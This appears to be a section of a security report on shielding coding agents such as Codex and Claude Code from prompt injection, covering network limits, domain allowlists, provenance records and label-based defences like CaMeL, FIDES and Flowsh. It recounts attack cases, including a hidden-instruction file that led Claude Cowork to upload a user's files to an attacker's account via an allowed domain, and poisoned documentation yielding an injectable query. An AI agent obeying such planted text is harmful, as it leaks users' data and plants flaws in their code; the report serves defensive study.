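Reviewers miss many vulnerabilities, so it would help to keep hostile text away from the agent. Network limits do some of this by stopping the agent from opening pages that its user hasn't approved. They also stop it from sending secrets to strangers. OpenAI and Anthropic build these limits into their coding agents differently, but both designs are better at preventing leaks than at blocking hostile text.

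### Codex: an online setup and an offline agent

People can use Codex on OpenAI's servers or on their own computers. In the cloud version, OpenAI runs each task in an isolated container, which has no access to the user's machine, and divides the work into two phases:

1. A setup script installs the project's dependencies. It has internet access and can use any passwords or keys that the user has stored for the environment.
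2. Codex removes those secrets and hands over to the agent, which has no internet access unless the user has turned it on.

If the agent is hijacked by hostile text while it works, the stored secrets have already been removed and its commands can't contact an attacker. The setup phase is more exposed because installing a package can run code, as Cline's tampered release did. A malicious dependency could therefore steal the secrets before the agent starts.

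Users who turn on internet access can allow every domain, write their own list, or start from a preset list called "Common dependencies". They can also limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally just fetch information. This blocks requests that send or change it, such as POST and DELETE. Codex has offered optional internet access since June 2025, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the offline default and the list of domains looked sensible. In September 2026, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's guide to internet access, *智能体互联网访问*, still gave the same default and presets.

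On a user's own computer, Codex also blocks network access by default for the commands it runs. If the user turns network access on, it is unrestricted unless they also enable a proxy, a program that passes traffic to the internet and can refuse some of it. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, that combines file and network rules in one profile. Network access is off by default in that system too.

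### Claude Code: a proxy that checks domain names

Anthropic says Claude Code's local sandbox is off until the user turns it on. The sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows. If it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, but a firm can make Claude Code exit instead.

With the sandbox on, commands have no direct connection to the internet. They have to go through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox:

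1. A command asks the proxy to connect it to a named host, such as a package registry.
2. The proxy checks the name against the user's lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts out empty.
3. If the host is on neither list, Claude Code normally asks the user, who can allow it for the current session or permanently. In auto mode, a classifier decides.
4. If the name passes, the proxy looks up the address behind it and refuses to connect if it finds only local addresses, such as the user's own machine.

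A firm can also have the proxy refuse every unlisted host without asking anyone.

By default the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can check the host's name but not the content. Anthropic warns that a program inside the sandbox might exploit this to reach a host that isn't on the list. It suggests that organisations with stricter needs run their own proxy to inspect the traffic.

The sandbox's list doesn't cover Claude Code's own tools for searching the web and fetching pages, which follow separate permission rules. Even if a firm sets a very short list, the agent can still read other sites with its page-fetching tool. However, if a user permanently approves a domain for either the fetching tool or sandboxed commands, the other can reach it too.

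Claude may also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Users can turn these retries off, but before version 2.1.285 a settings file in the project could turn them back on. Whoever wrote the project's files could therefore override the user's choice.

In Claude Code's cloud version, the agent is online by default. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists four levels of network access:

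- None blocks the session's own outgoing connections.
- Trusted, the default, allows a preset list that includes package registries, GitHub and the big cloud providers.
- Custom allows domains that the user chooses.
- Full allows everything.

Some traffic gets through at every level. GitHub requests use a separate proxy, which keeps the user's real GitHub credentials out of the agent's virtual machine and lets the agent push code only to the branch it is working on. Connectors to outside services send their traffic through Anthropic's servers. So even at None, an agent can read a GitHub issue or a document from a connected service.

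### Data going out and text coming in

To steal a password through instructions injected into a web page, an attacker has to get those instructions to the agent, have the agent find the password, and receive the password over a network connection. Blocking outgoing traffic prevents the last step, even if the agent has followed every malicious instruction.

Once an agent has read hostile text and written a vulnerability into a patch, the attack needs no outgoing connection, because the user adds the flaw to the codebase by merging the patch. Network limits can prevent this attack only if the hostile text has to come over the network while the agent is working.

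Codex has a setting that limits the types of web requests an agent can make. Blocking POST requests removes the usual way to upload a file, although a GET request can still carry a little data in its URL. But blocking POST doesn't stop the agent from reading a poisoned page, because programs read web pages with GET requests.

GitHub's Copilot coding agent also works behind a firewall with a recommended list of allowed hosts. GitHub says the firewall helps manage the risk of leaks, including leaks caused by malicious instructions.

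Even leaks can get past a list of approved domains. Anthropic describes a case that an outside party reported in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. The product's list had to include the address that programs use to send requests to Claude. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the list.

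Anthropic responded by adding a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential. This blocked the upload route, but it wouldn't stop Claude from reading a similar file and following instructions that don't require an upload. Anthropic now thinks of an approved domain as a "capability grant", meaning the agent gains everything the domain can do. The equivalent worry for the integrity of the agent's output is that the agent can read everything anyone has published on that domain.

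### What cached search changes

Codex's web search is separate from its commands' network access. By default, it uses a cached mode that returns results from an index of web pages maintained by OpenAI and doesn't fetch the pages themselves. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection from arbitrary live content. Users can switch to live search or turn search off. If they remove the sandbox by choosing full access, search also becomes live by default.

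Cached search should make some attacks harder. The agent never contacts the site, so the site's owner can't show it a special version of the page or collect a secret that a hijacked agent has put into the page's address. The search query goes to OpenAI, which already processes the agent's prompt. An attacker also has to get malicious text into the index before the agent searches.

But saving a page doesn't make it safe. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a similar option in ChatGPT for organisations with strict data rules. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, reports OpenAI's warning that saved pages can still contain malicious instructions. A poisoned code example would also remain in a saved page. The CodePoisonRAG attack worked through a stored index, and the search retrieved the poisoned example every time.

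If the owner of a documentation site corrected the page in the customer lookup example, an index might also keep serving the old version until its next update. Pages update on different schedules, and ChatGPT's offline results may not show when OpenAI saved them. A developer who checked the live page after the correction could find nothing wrong with it.

*Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a third mode that Codex gained in June 2026. It runs live searches but opens only pages whose addresses OpenAI's servers approve. The agent gets fresher results than it would from the cache and is less exposed than it would be with unrestricted browsing. How much this helps against poisoned documentation depends on how the servers choose the addresses and whether a stranger can edit those pages.

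OpenAI's Agents API, which developers use to build their own agents, has a less cautious default. According to OpenAI, it uses live search if a developer adds the search tool without choosing a mode. Developers can switch to cached search or limit results to as many as 100 domains they choose.

### Which routes the limits close

The table lists seven ways that hostile text can reach an agent. "Offline" means the agent's commands have no network access while it works, which is the default in Codex cloud.

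| Route | Does an offline agent phase close it? | Does a domain list close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Live web pages | Yes for commands, but web search and page-fetching tools may need separate limits | Only for sites that aren't on the list |
| Cached web search | No, unless the user turns search off | No, though a separate filter on the search tool can narrow it |
| Package registries | Yes, while the agent works | Not if the list includes the registry, as both companies' presets do |
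| Dependencies installed during setup | No, because the files are already there | No, though a list that covers setup can limit where packages come from |
| Issues | Not if the text comes with the task or through a built-in tool | No, for the same reason |
| Files already in the project | No | No |
| Connected tools | Not if the tool has its own connection | Not if its traffic bypasses the list |

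Neither control blocks the route used in the bug-report experiments. Peng's and Trad's groups put the hostile request in the issue that the agent had to fix, so an offline agent would have received it too. If a user gives Codex only a link to an issue, an offline agent can't open it, but it also can't fix the bug until somebody supplies the text.

Dependencies are a less obvious route because the download happens before the agent starts. A package can include documentation, comments and example code, which the agent may read to learn how to use the library. In Codex cloud, the list of domains applies only to the agent phase, so it doesn't limit what the setup script downloads. In Claude Code's cloud version, the setup script has the same network access as the session. Anthropic saves the result and reuses it for about seven days, so a bad package could be in every session that starts from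 that copy.

Files in the project can also affect the agent before it reads the task. Anthropic says that between mid-2025 and January 2026 it received reports of three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code ran code before asking the user whether to trust the folder. In the most direct case, a settings file in the project defined a command that ran automatically at startup. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it processes such files. This protects the host if the user rejects the folder, but if the user accepts it, the agent can still read all the text in it.

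Anthropic points out that checking a connected tool doesn't check the data it returns. A GitHub connector can pass every malware test and still load a poisoned README, a project's introductory file. A tool that runs on someone else's server can also change after the user has approved it. Anthropic recommends scanning what connected tools return as carefully as web pages, but acknowledges that this takes time and isn't a perfect defence.

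### Why an approved domain is not approved content

OpenAI's preset list contains about 70 domains, including the code hosts GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and SourceForge, and the main registries for Python, JavaScript and Rust packages. Anthropic's Trusted list is longer and includes GitHub's service for sharing snippets of text and code, and Amazon and Google storage domains where customers keep their own files.

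Developers need many of these sites, and reputable companies run them, but almost anyone can open an account on a code host or package registry and publish there. The planted file in the Downloads folder contained instructions for Codex to install the npm package function-color, which was on a registry that both lists allow.

A domain rule that allows access to a library's official project on GitHub also allows access to a stranger's altered copy, because both have addresses on github.com. Claude Code's local proxy doesn't normally decrypt traffic, so it can't identify which project a command is requesting or enforce a narrower rule.

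Claude Code's cloud version comes closer because its GitHub proxy limits some requests, including downloads of released files, to projects the user has attached to the session. However, source files from any public project remain available through another GitHub domain, which is on the Trusted list.

Firms can make the list more protective by approving fewer destinations. They could allow only an internal registry of packages that staff have checked, but staff would then have to check every package and update. The agent would still read the text in those packages, so staff would need to check documentation and examples for prompt injection as well as checking the code for malware. Anthropic says that traditional dependency checks, such as pinning versions and verifying signatures, address malicious code but miss prompt injection.

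Even a site with a single careful owner isn't completely safe. In the customer lookup example, an outsider had edited a page on the documentation site that the firm had approved.

### Fewer interruptions, less current information

The companies have good reasons for these designs. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, so people may pay more attention to the decisions that remain. OpenAI makes a similar argument for Codex, and adds that users can rely on enforced limits without trusting the agent's intentions.

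The 84% figure counts prompts, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped or whether the code got safer. Some of the missing prompts would have been about the code itself. In the mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically, a command can change source files in the workspace without a prompt, even if the user has set Claude Code to ask before edits. Users approved requests so readily that this probably loses little oversight, but it makes reviewing the finished patch more important.

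Both products can protect secrets more directly. Codex cloud removes stored keys before the agent starts. Claude Code can show commands a placeholder instead of a real key, and the proxy swaps in the real key on requests to approved hosts. Users have to set this up, and it requires an experimental feature that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. Otherwise, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can by default read files containing credentials, and the user depends on the network limits to keep those credentials on the machine.

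The main drawback of network isolation is that the agent can't look things up. The model may not know about a library's latest version, and the project folder may not contain the library's documentation. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* gives looking up documentation as a reason to allow Codex network access. OpenAI puts a warning label on that setting because network access increases the risk of prompt injection, which the company says the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address.

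Staying offline could make the code less secure in some cases, because an agent that can't read a recent security notice might use a function that the library's developers have since declared unsafe. A project has to weigh this risk against the chance that the agent will read something hostile online. The experiments on poisoned text didn't compare the same agents with and without network access, so they don't show which risk is greater.

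Some ordinary tools also don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Docker, which runs programs in containers, is incompatible with it, and most database programs can't connect through the proxy even to an approved host. Users can exempt particular commands, which then run with the user's full access and no network limits. If a user exempts a script in the workspace, Claude can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises reviewing such a script each time Claude asks to run it.

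### NVIDIA's required controls and the code they affect

NVIDIA lists three mandatory controls for coding agents: block network connections except to known-good destinations, block writes outside the workspace, and block changes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are stored. NVIDIA designed them to limit what an attacker can do after a successful prompt injection. Two of them can also affect the code the agent delivers.

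Network isolation affects the code if it keeps the agent away from a hostile page or package. NVIDIA recommends narrow lists of allowed hosts and a person's approval for any other host. It also says that software should never save an approval, because access granted for a legitimate request can be used in a later attack. Claude Code is less strict and lets a user approve a host for a session or permanently. In auto mode, approval for an unlisted host lasts only for the command that needs it, which is closer to NVIDIA's advice, but a classifier gives the approval instead of a person.

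Blocking writes outside the workspace mainly protects the host and usually doesn't affect the patch. One possible exception is an attack NVIDIA warns about, in which the attacker installs a tampered copy of Python or Node, the programs that run Python and JavaScript code. If the developer then built software with that copy, the result could be compromised even though its source was clean, as with XcodeGhost. Building the release on a separate, clean machine would avoid this.

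The rule on configuration files has the clearest effect on code, because some of those files contain instructions for how the agent should write it. An attacker who got an agent to change one could influence every later patch in the project. Blocking the change limits the damage to the current session but doesn't protect the patch the agent is already writing.

NVIDIA recommends making this block absolute, so that only a person editing the file directly can change it. Codex makes several configuration folders read-only, and Claude Code's sandbox protects its settings, skills and automatic commands. But neither tool's published list of protected paths includes the main instruction file in the project folder, which is AGENTS.md for Codex and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Teams often want the agent to update that file. NVIDIA counts CLAUDE.md among the files an agent should never change, so a firm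 following that advice would have to block those edits itself.

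## SLSA and data-flow labels: tracking where code came from

Hostile text can still reach an agent despite network limits, so a firm may also want to track where its code came from. Security engineers use the word provenance for two things. Build and release records show which source files went into a piece of software, which service compiled them and who approved the change. Data-flow labels track what information influenced a program, or an agent, while it worked. Only the labels could connect the unsafe customer lookup to the edited documentation page, but they are much harder to apply to coding agents.

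### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and the formula's designers aim to make it impractical to find a second file with the same hash. A hash therefore identifies a file's exact contents, whereas a version number is only a name the publisher chose.

A project that pins a dependency always asks for the same version. If it pins only the version number, it accepts whatever the registry or code host supplies under that number. Pinning the hash as well makes the project reject any contents that don't match it. The Plugin4Shell disclosure of September 2026 concerned a pinned version whose contents went unverified.

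An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced a piece of software. It identifies a file by its hash and adds a claim, for example that a certain build service compiled it from a certain commit (a saved set of changes in the project's history). The open-source framework in-toto provides a common format for such statements. It can also check a whole chain of them:

1. The project's owner signs a list of the steps in a release and who may carry out each one.
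2. Each step produces a signed record with the hashes of the files that went in and came out.
3. The customer's software checks that the files leaving one step are the files entering the next.

If someone swaps a file between two steps, the hashes no longer match.

Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need for long-lived signing keys that a thief could steal. An automated release job proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes. The job signs the package with a temporary key, deletes the key, and records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. A project can watch the log for signatures made in its name. The npm registry uses Sigstore for signed build records like those Cline adopted after its unauthorised release.

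### SLSA's build and source levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for grading how well a project protects its software against tampering. Version 1.2 has a build track and a source track.

SLSA's *Build* page sets out four levels. Level 0 has no requirements. Level 1 requires a record of how the project built the package, which mainly helps people find mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs that record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened build service to protect against tampering during the build, as happened at SolarWinds.

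SLSA dropped its requirements for source code in version 1.0 and brought them back in 1.2. Level 1 of the source track requires version control. Level 2 focuses on history and provenance, and level 3 on technical controls that the project enforces continuously. Level 4 adds review by a second person.

The repository's owner alone defines the expected process. One firm might require a security specialist to approve every change to a database query, while another might require only that the tests pass. Both could have accurate records that they followed their own rules. Customers can read the attestations and decide whether the rules were good enough.

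### One patch from commit to release

Suppose the firm in the customer lookup example keeps all these records. The agent writes the unsafe query, the developer commits the patch, a colleague approves it, and the firm releases the new version.

| Step | Record | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| The developer commits the patch | Commit hash and signature | These are the exact files, and someone with the developer's key signed them |
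| A colleague approves it and the project merges it | Source attestation | The project applied its own rules to this change |
| The build service compiles it | Build attestation | This service made this package from that commit |
| The release job publishes it | Sigstore signature and log entry | This job signed this package at this time |
| A customer installs it | Verification summary | A checker compared the package's attestations with a stated policy, and they passed |

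All of these records can be accurate even if the package contains a query that lets a visitor take over the database. The developer's signature doesn't show who or what wrote the code or whether the developer read it, and the approval doesn't show that the colleague thought about security.

Once somebody finds the flaw, the firm can use the records to match any customer's copy to an exact commit and list every release that contains the query. If it trusts its build service, it can also conclude that the flaw came from the source and not from tampering with the build. But none of the records includes the documentation page, because the build never used it.

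### Biba's low-water-mark rule

In 1977 Kenneth Biba of MITRE published a model for stopping unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. The model gives every program and file an integrity level. Under Biba's strict policy, a program can't read anything below its own level or write to anything above it, so an agent working at the level of the firm's code couldn't open a public web page.

Biba's low-water-mark policy lets a program read anything, but reading less trusted data lowers the program's own level:

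level after reading = min(level before reading, level of the data)

From then on, the program may write only to files at or below its new level.

Suppose the user's request and the firm's own code are at level 2 and public web pages are at level 1. The agent starts at level 2, reads the project and writes a search form. It then opens the documentation page and drops to level 1. Everything it writes after that is at level 1, including the query and the tests. It has to put them in new files, because it can no longer edit the search form or the firm's existing code, which are at level 2.

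The label does not depend on the code's quality. Even if nobody had tampered with the page and the agent had written a perfect parameterised query, that query would be at level 1. The rule has to be this cautious because it is hard to tell which parts of a prompt affected a model's answer. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that traditional tracking tools follow values through a program's memory. A language model can reword what it read, or let the text influence a decision without copying any of it.

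Low labels also spread. The next session that reads the lookup code drops to level 1 too, even if it never goes online. If the task comes from a public bug report, the agent is at level 1 before it writes any code. Nearly all the code that agents write would soon be at the lowest level, so reviewers couldn't use the labels to decide where to look.

Something therefore has to re-approve code and raise its level again. A human reviewer can do this, though reviewers miss many flaws. Raising the level automatically when tests pass would be a poor substitute, because most of the patches that passed in Trad's experiment were vulnerable.

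### CaMeL: a fixed plan and a model without tools

Two systems from 2025 try to avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, builds on a design with two language models that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request but no outside text. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
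2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything it computes from the value gets the same tags.
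5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy for that tool, which allows or refuses the call.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder. Hostile text in that email can't make the agent forward the whole inbox, because the plan has no such step, but the text could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address. CaMeL tags the address as coming from an email, so the system can ask the user before sending anything to an address they don't already trust.

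*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks that attackers try to hijack. Tallam and Miller blame many of the failures on CaMeL treating all untrusted data as equally risky. They also estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a task in which the quarantined model reads ten emails could take more than ten seconds. Both work for a security company, and their time estimate uses the speed of GPT-4, which is long out of date.

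Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper, in a passage that Willison quotes, calls this a burden on users and warns that people tire of security decisions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the CaMeL paper also showed that an attacker could get some information out of the system indirectly, for example by triggering an error.

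### FIDES: untrusted text behind variable names

Microsoft's FIDES doesn't fix the whole plan in advance. Its model chooses one step at a time, as Codex and Claude Code do. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain the steps:

1. FIDES gives each message and tool result two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it.
2. When a tool returns data less trusted than the current prompt, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
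3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing what it contains.
4. If the model needs to know something about the contents, it can put a question to a quarantined model. It can restrict the reply to yes or no, which leaves almost no room for a hostile instruction.
5. The model can also open the variable. The whole prompt then becomes untrusted, as under Biba's rule.
6. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels. An action with serious consequences needs a trusted prompt, and private data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

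Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks. The version they tested didn't restrict replies to yes or no. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without an attack, with a simple average in the last column.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
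| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The second agent works much like Biba's rule, because one untrusted result lowers the label of the whole prompt. It completed only half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. FIDES recovered about 8 points of that loss, and with o1, a stronger model, its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. The paper also reports a loss of only 6.3% compared with an ordinary agent, but that result used o1 with the label checks switched off. With GPT-4o and the checks on, FIDES was 34 points behind the unprotected agent.

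Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES deliberately blocked. A request to fix the bug described in an issue has the same form, so these rules could also block a coding agent from carrying it out.

The security results look better. Attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without label checks, and never against FIDES with them. But Costa and colleagues reached these counts after removing some successes that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had recorded, including three against the full version of FIDES. Some were misjudged, because FIDES or another defence had blocked the harmful action. Others changed only text, without altering the agent's actions or leaking anything private, and an attack that plants a flaw in code can be of this kind.

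### Whether generated code falls into the gap

According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL is explicitly not meant to prevent attacks that change only text, such as a poisoned document that leads to a misleading summary. Three people who worked on CaMeL also contributed to a later paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025), which makes the same point about CaMeL's design. In its example, an agent emails a user's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar can't change the recipient or add another action, but it can change what the email says.

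Generated code can have the same problem. For the customer lookup, a CaMeL-style plan might be to read the documentation, have the quarantined model write the function, and save it in the project. The edited page changes only the text of the function, not the steps in the plan.

The outcome then depends on the policy for saving files. If the policy allows untrusted text in source files, the unsafe query is saved. If the policy forbids it, the agent can't use what it learned from the documentation. If the system asks the user each time, the defence depends on human approval again. Code is also more dangerous than a misleading summary, because a server will run it.

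CaMeL's tags could still help here. The interpreter would tag the function as coming from an outside page, and a firm could send code with that tag to a security reviewer. This would work only if most of the project's code didn't have the tag, so the spread of low labels is a problem.

Tallam and Miller propose scanning what the agent produces for suspicious links and phrases. An unsafe database query needs neither.

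Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss coding agents separately and list insecure code first among the threats. In the safest design they consider, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of the library's functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent sees only this list, so in the customer lookup case it would not have seen the unsafe example.

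The agent would also miss any warning in the documentation about unsafe queries, since the design removes all explanations and examples. A list of functions is no use for fixing a bug described in ordinary language, because the agent has to act on the description. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* calls tasks like this the deepest open problem in the field. For now, systems such as CaMeL ask the user to approve the action.

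### Flowsh and other successors from 2026

Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with CaMeLoT, software that checks the whole plan before it runs. It maps every path the plan could take and tests each one against rules about the order of actions, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model where, so the model can repair the plan. A firm could write a similar rule requiring a review before each release, and CaMeLoT would enforce that order but couldn't check whether the review was any good.

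*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026) is closer to the everyday work of coding agents. It adds labels to the shell, the program through which an agent runs commands. Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox that monitors which files the command opens and which hosts it contacts, and combines the labels of everything the command might have read. It holds back file changes until it has checked them against a policy, then saves them with the combined label. A later session that reads one of those files takes on its label, as with Biba's rule. LOMAC, a system from 2000, applied the low-water-mark idea to ordinary operating systems, but it tracked only integrity.

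The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They separately ran 19 injection attacks on office and programming tasks, under the worst-case assumption that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading the hostile text.

| Defence | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, approvals possible | Tasks completed, no approvals | Successful attacks, no approvals |
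|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 9.7 | 77.5% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Sandbox modelled on Claude Code's | 10.0 | 64.4% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Labels on the agent only | 9.4 | 67.8% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 0.4 | 67.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

Flowsh needed far fewer approvals than the two sandboxes, but the comparison favours it. The researchers added an approval request for every action that a defence couldn't guarantee was safe, so the sandboxes get about ten requests per task that their users wouldn't normally see. They also assumed that the approver never makes a mistake. Without approvals, the sandbox modelled on Claude Code's completed slightly more of the Terminal-Bench tasks than Flowsh and stopped all but three attacks.

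Flowsh made completed tasks take 17% to 34% longer. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey from March 2026, had already listed running time and the lack of good rules for relaxing labels when it is safe as weaknesses of label systems.

Flowsh's tests didn't cover output integrity. Eleven of the 19 attacks tried to overwrite a protected file that runs automatically, and eight tried to send out private data. None tried to plant a flaw in ordinary source code. Under the test policy, a command that had read untrusted data could write to any unprotected file in the task folder, so Flowsh would have saved the unsafe lookup query without asking for approval.

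The file would at least have an untrusted label. But Flowsh stores labels in the developer's local file system, and Git, the version-control system most projects use, doesn't save them. The label would be gone by the time a colleague reviewed the patch.

Kim and colleagues treated package registries as trusted in the Terminal-Bench tests, although strangers can publish there. Installing a package often means writing outside the task folder, so treating registries as untrusted would probably have caused many more approval requests. Flowsh also gives everything from one host the same label, so it has the same weakness as a list of approved domains.

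All these systems assume that the agent itself can be trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a follow-up to FIDES, lists the user, the planning model and the tools as trusted. An attacker who replaces the agent's own software, as happened with the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, could ignore or remove the labels.

### Records of an agent's prompts, sources and edits

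Projects can also keep a record of each agent session beside the code. The record preserves evidence that would otherwise be lost, and because it doesn't block any of the agent's actions, it doesn't stop the agent from completing tasks.

The best-known proposal is Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format from January for recording which code came from an AI, which model wrote it and which conversation led to it. Git's "blame" command shows who last changed a line but, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, not whether the change came from a person, an AI or both.

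Morph's *Agent Trace* (2026), a company blog post, lists Cognition, Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Jules, Amp and OpenCode as backers of the Agent Trace format but gives no figures for its use. In April the consultancy Thoughtworks put Agent Trace in its "Assess" category, for ideas worth exploring, and reported early interest from teams.

Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a more detailed format that combines a record of who or what produced each piece of code with a replay of the session, including messages, tool calls and the model's reasoning. A tool called agentdiff already adds a signed record to each commit made with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and several other agents. The record contains the agent's name, the model, an excerpt of the prompt and the exact lines the agent wrote.

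These records would help more if they included what the agent read. In the customer lookup case, an excerpt of the prompt might show only the developer's request, but a full replay would include the documentation page as the agent saw it, even if the attacker had since deleted it or changed it back.

With a full record, a reviewer could see that a database query came from a session that had read an outside page, and then compare the query with the page. This would be more specific than labelling the whole project untrusted, but the comparison would take time, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the flaw.

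Session records would probably be most useful after an incident. Suppose the firm learns in June that an outsider edited the documentation page in March. It could search its records for every session that opened the page in those months and review the resulting patches. Without such records, it could only search for code that resembles the known flaw. The build attestations would then show which releases contained those patches, so the firm could warn the right customers. In-toto's format allows new kinds of statement, so a project could attach a session record to a commit's hash and keep it in the same system as the build records.

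A session record can't prove that the page caused the flaw. *Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, a tool that examines an agent's records afterwards and tries to infer which sources influenced which actions, even when the agent reworded the text or reused it in a later session. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, also describes Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive details of a tool call.

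Signing a session record wouldn't show that it was complete. The record usually comes from the developer's computer, where a hijacked agent or a tampered extension might omit parts of it. Full records can also contain passwords and customers' data, which a firm may not want in its project history.

Full session records would also preserve the attacker's text. If a project stored them in its own folder, an agent searching that folder months later could find the poisoned page and read it again, even with its network access turned off. A firm that keeps complete records would do better to store them where its agents can't read them.
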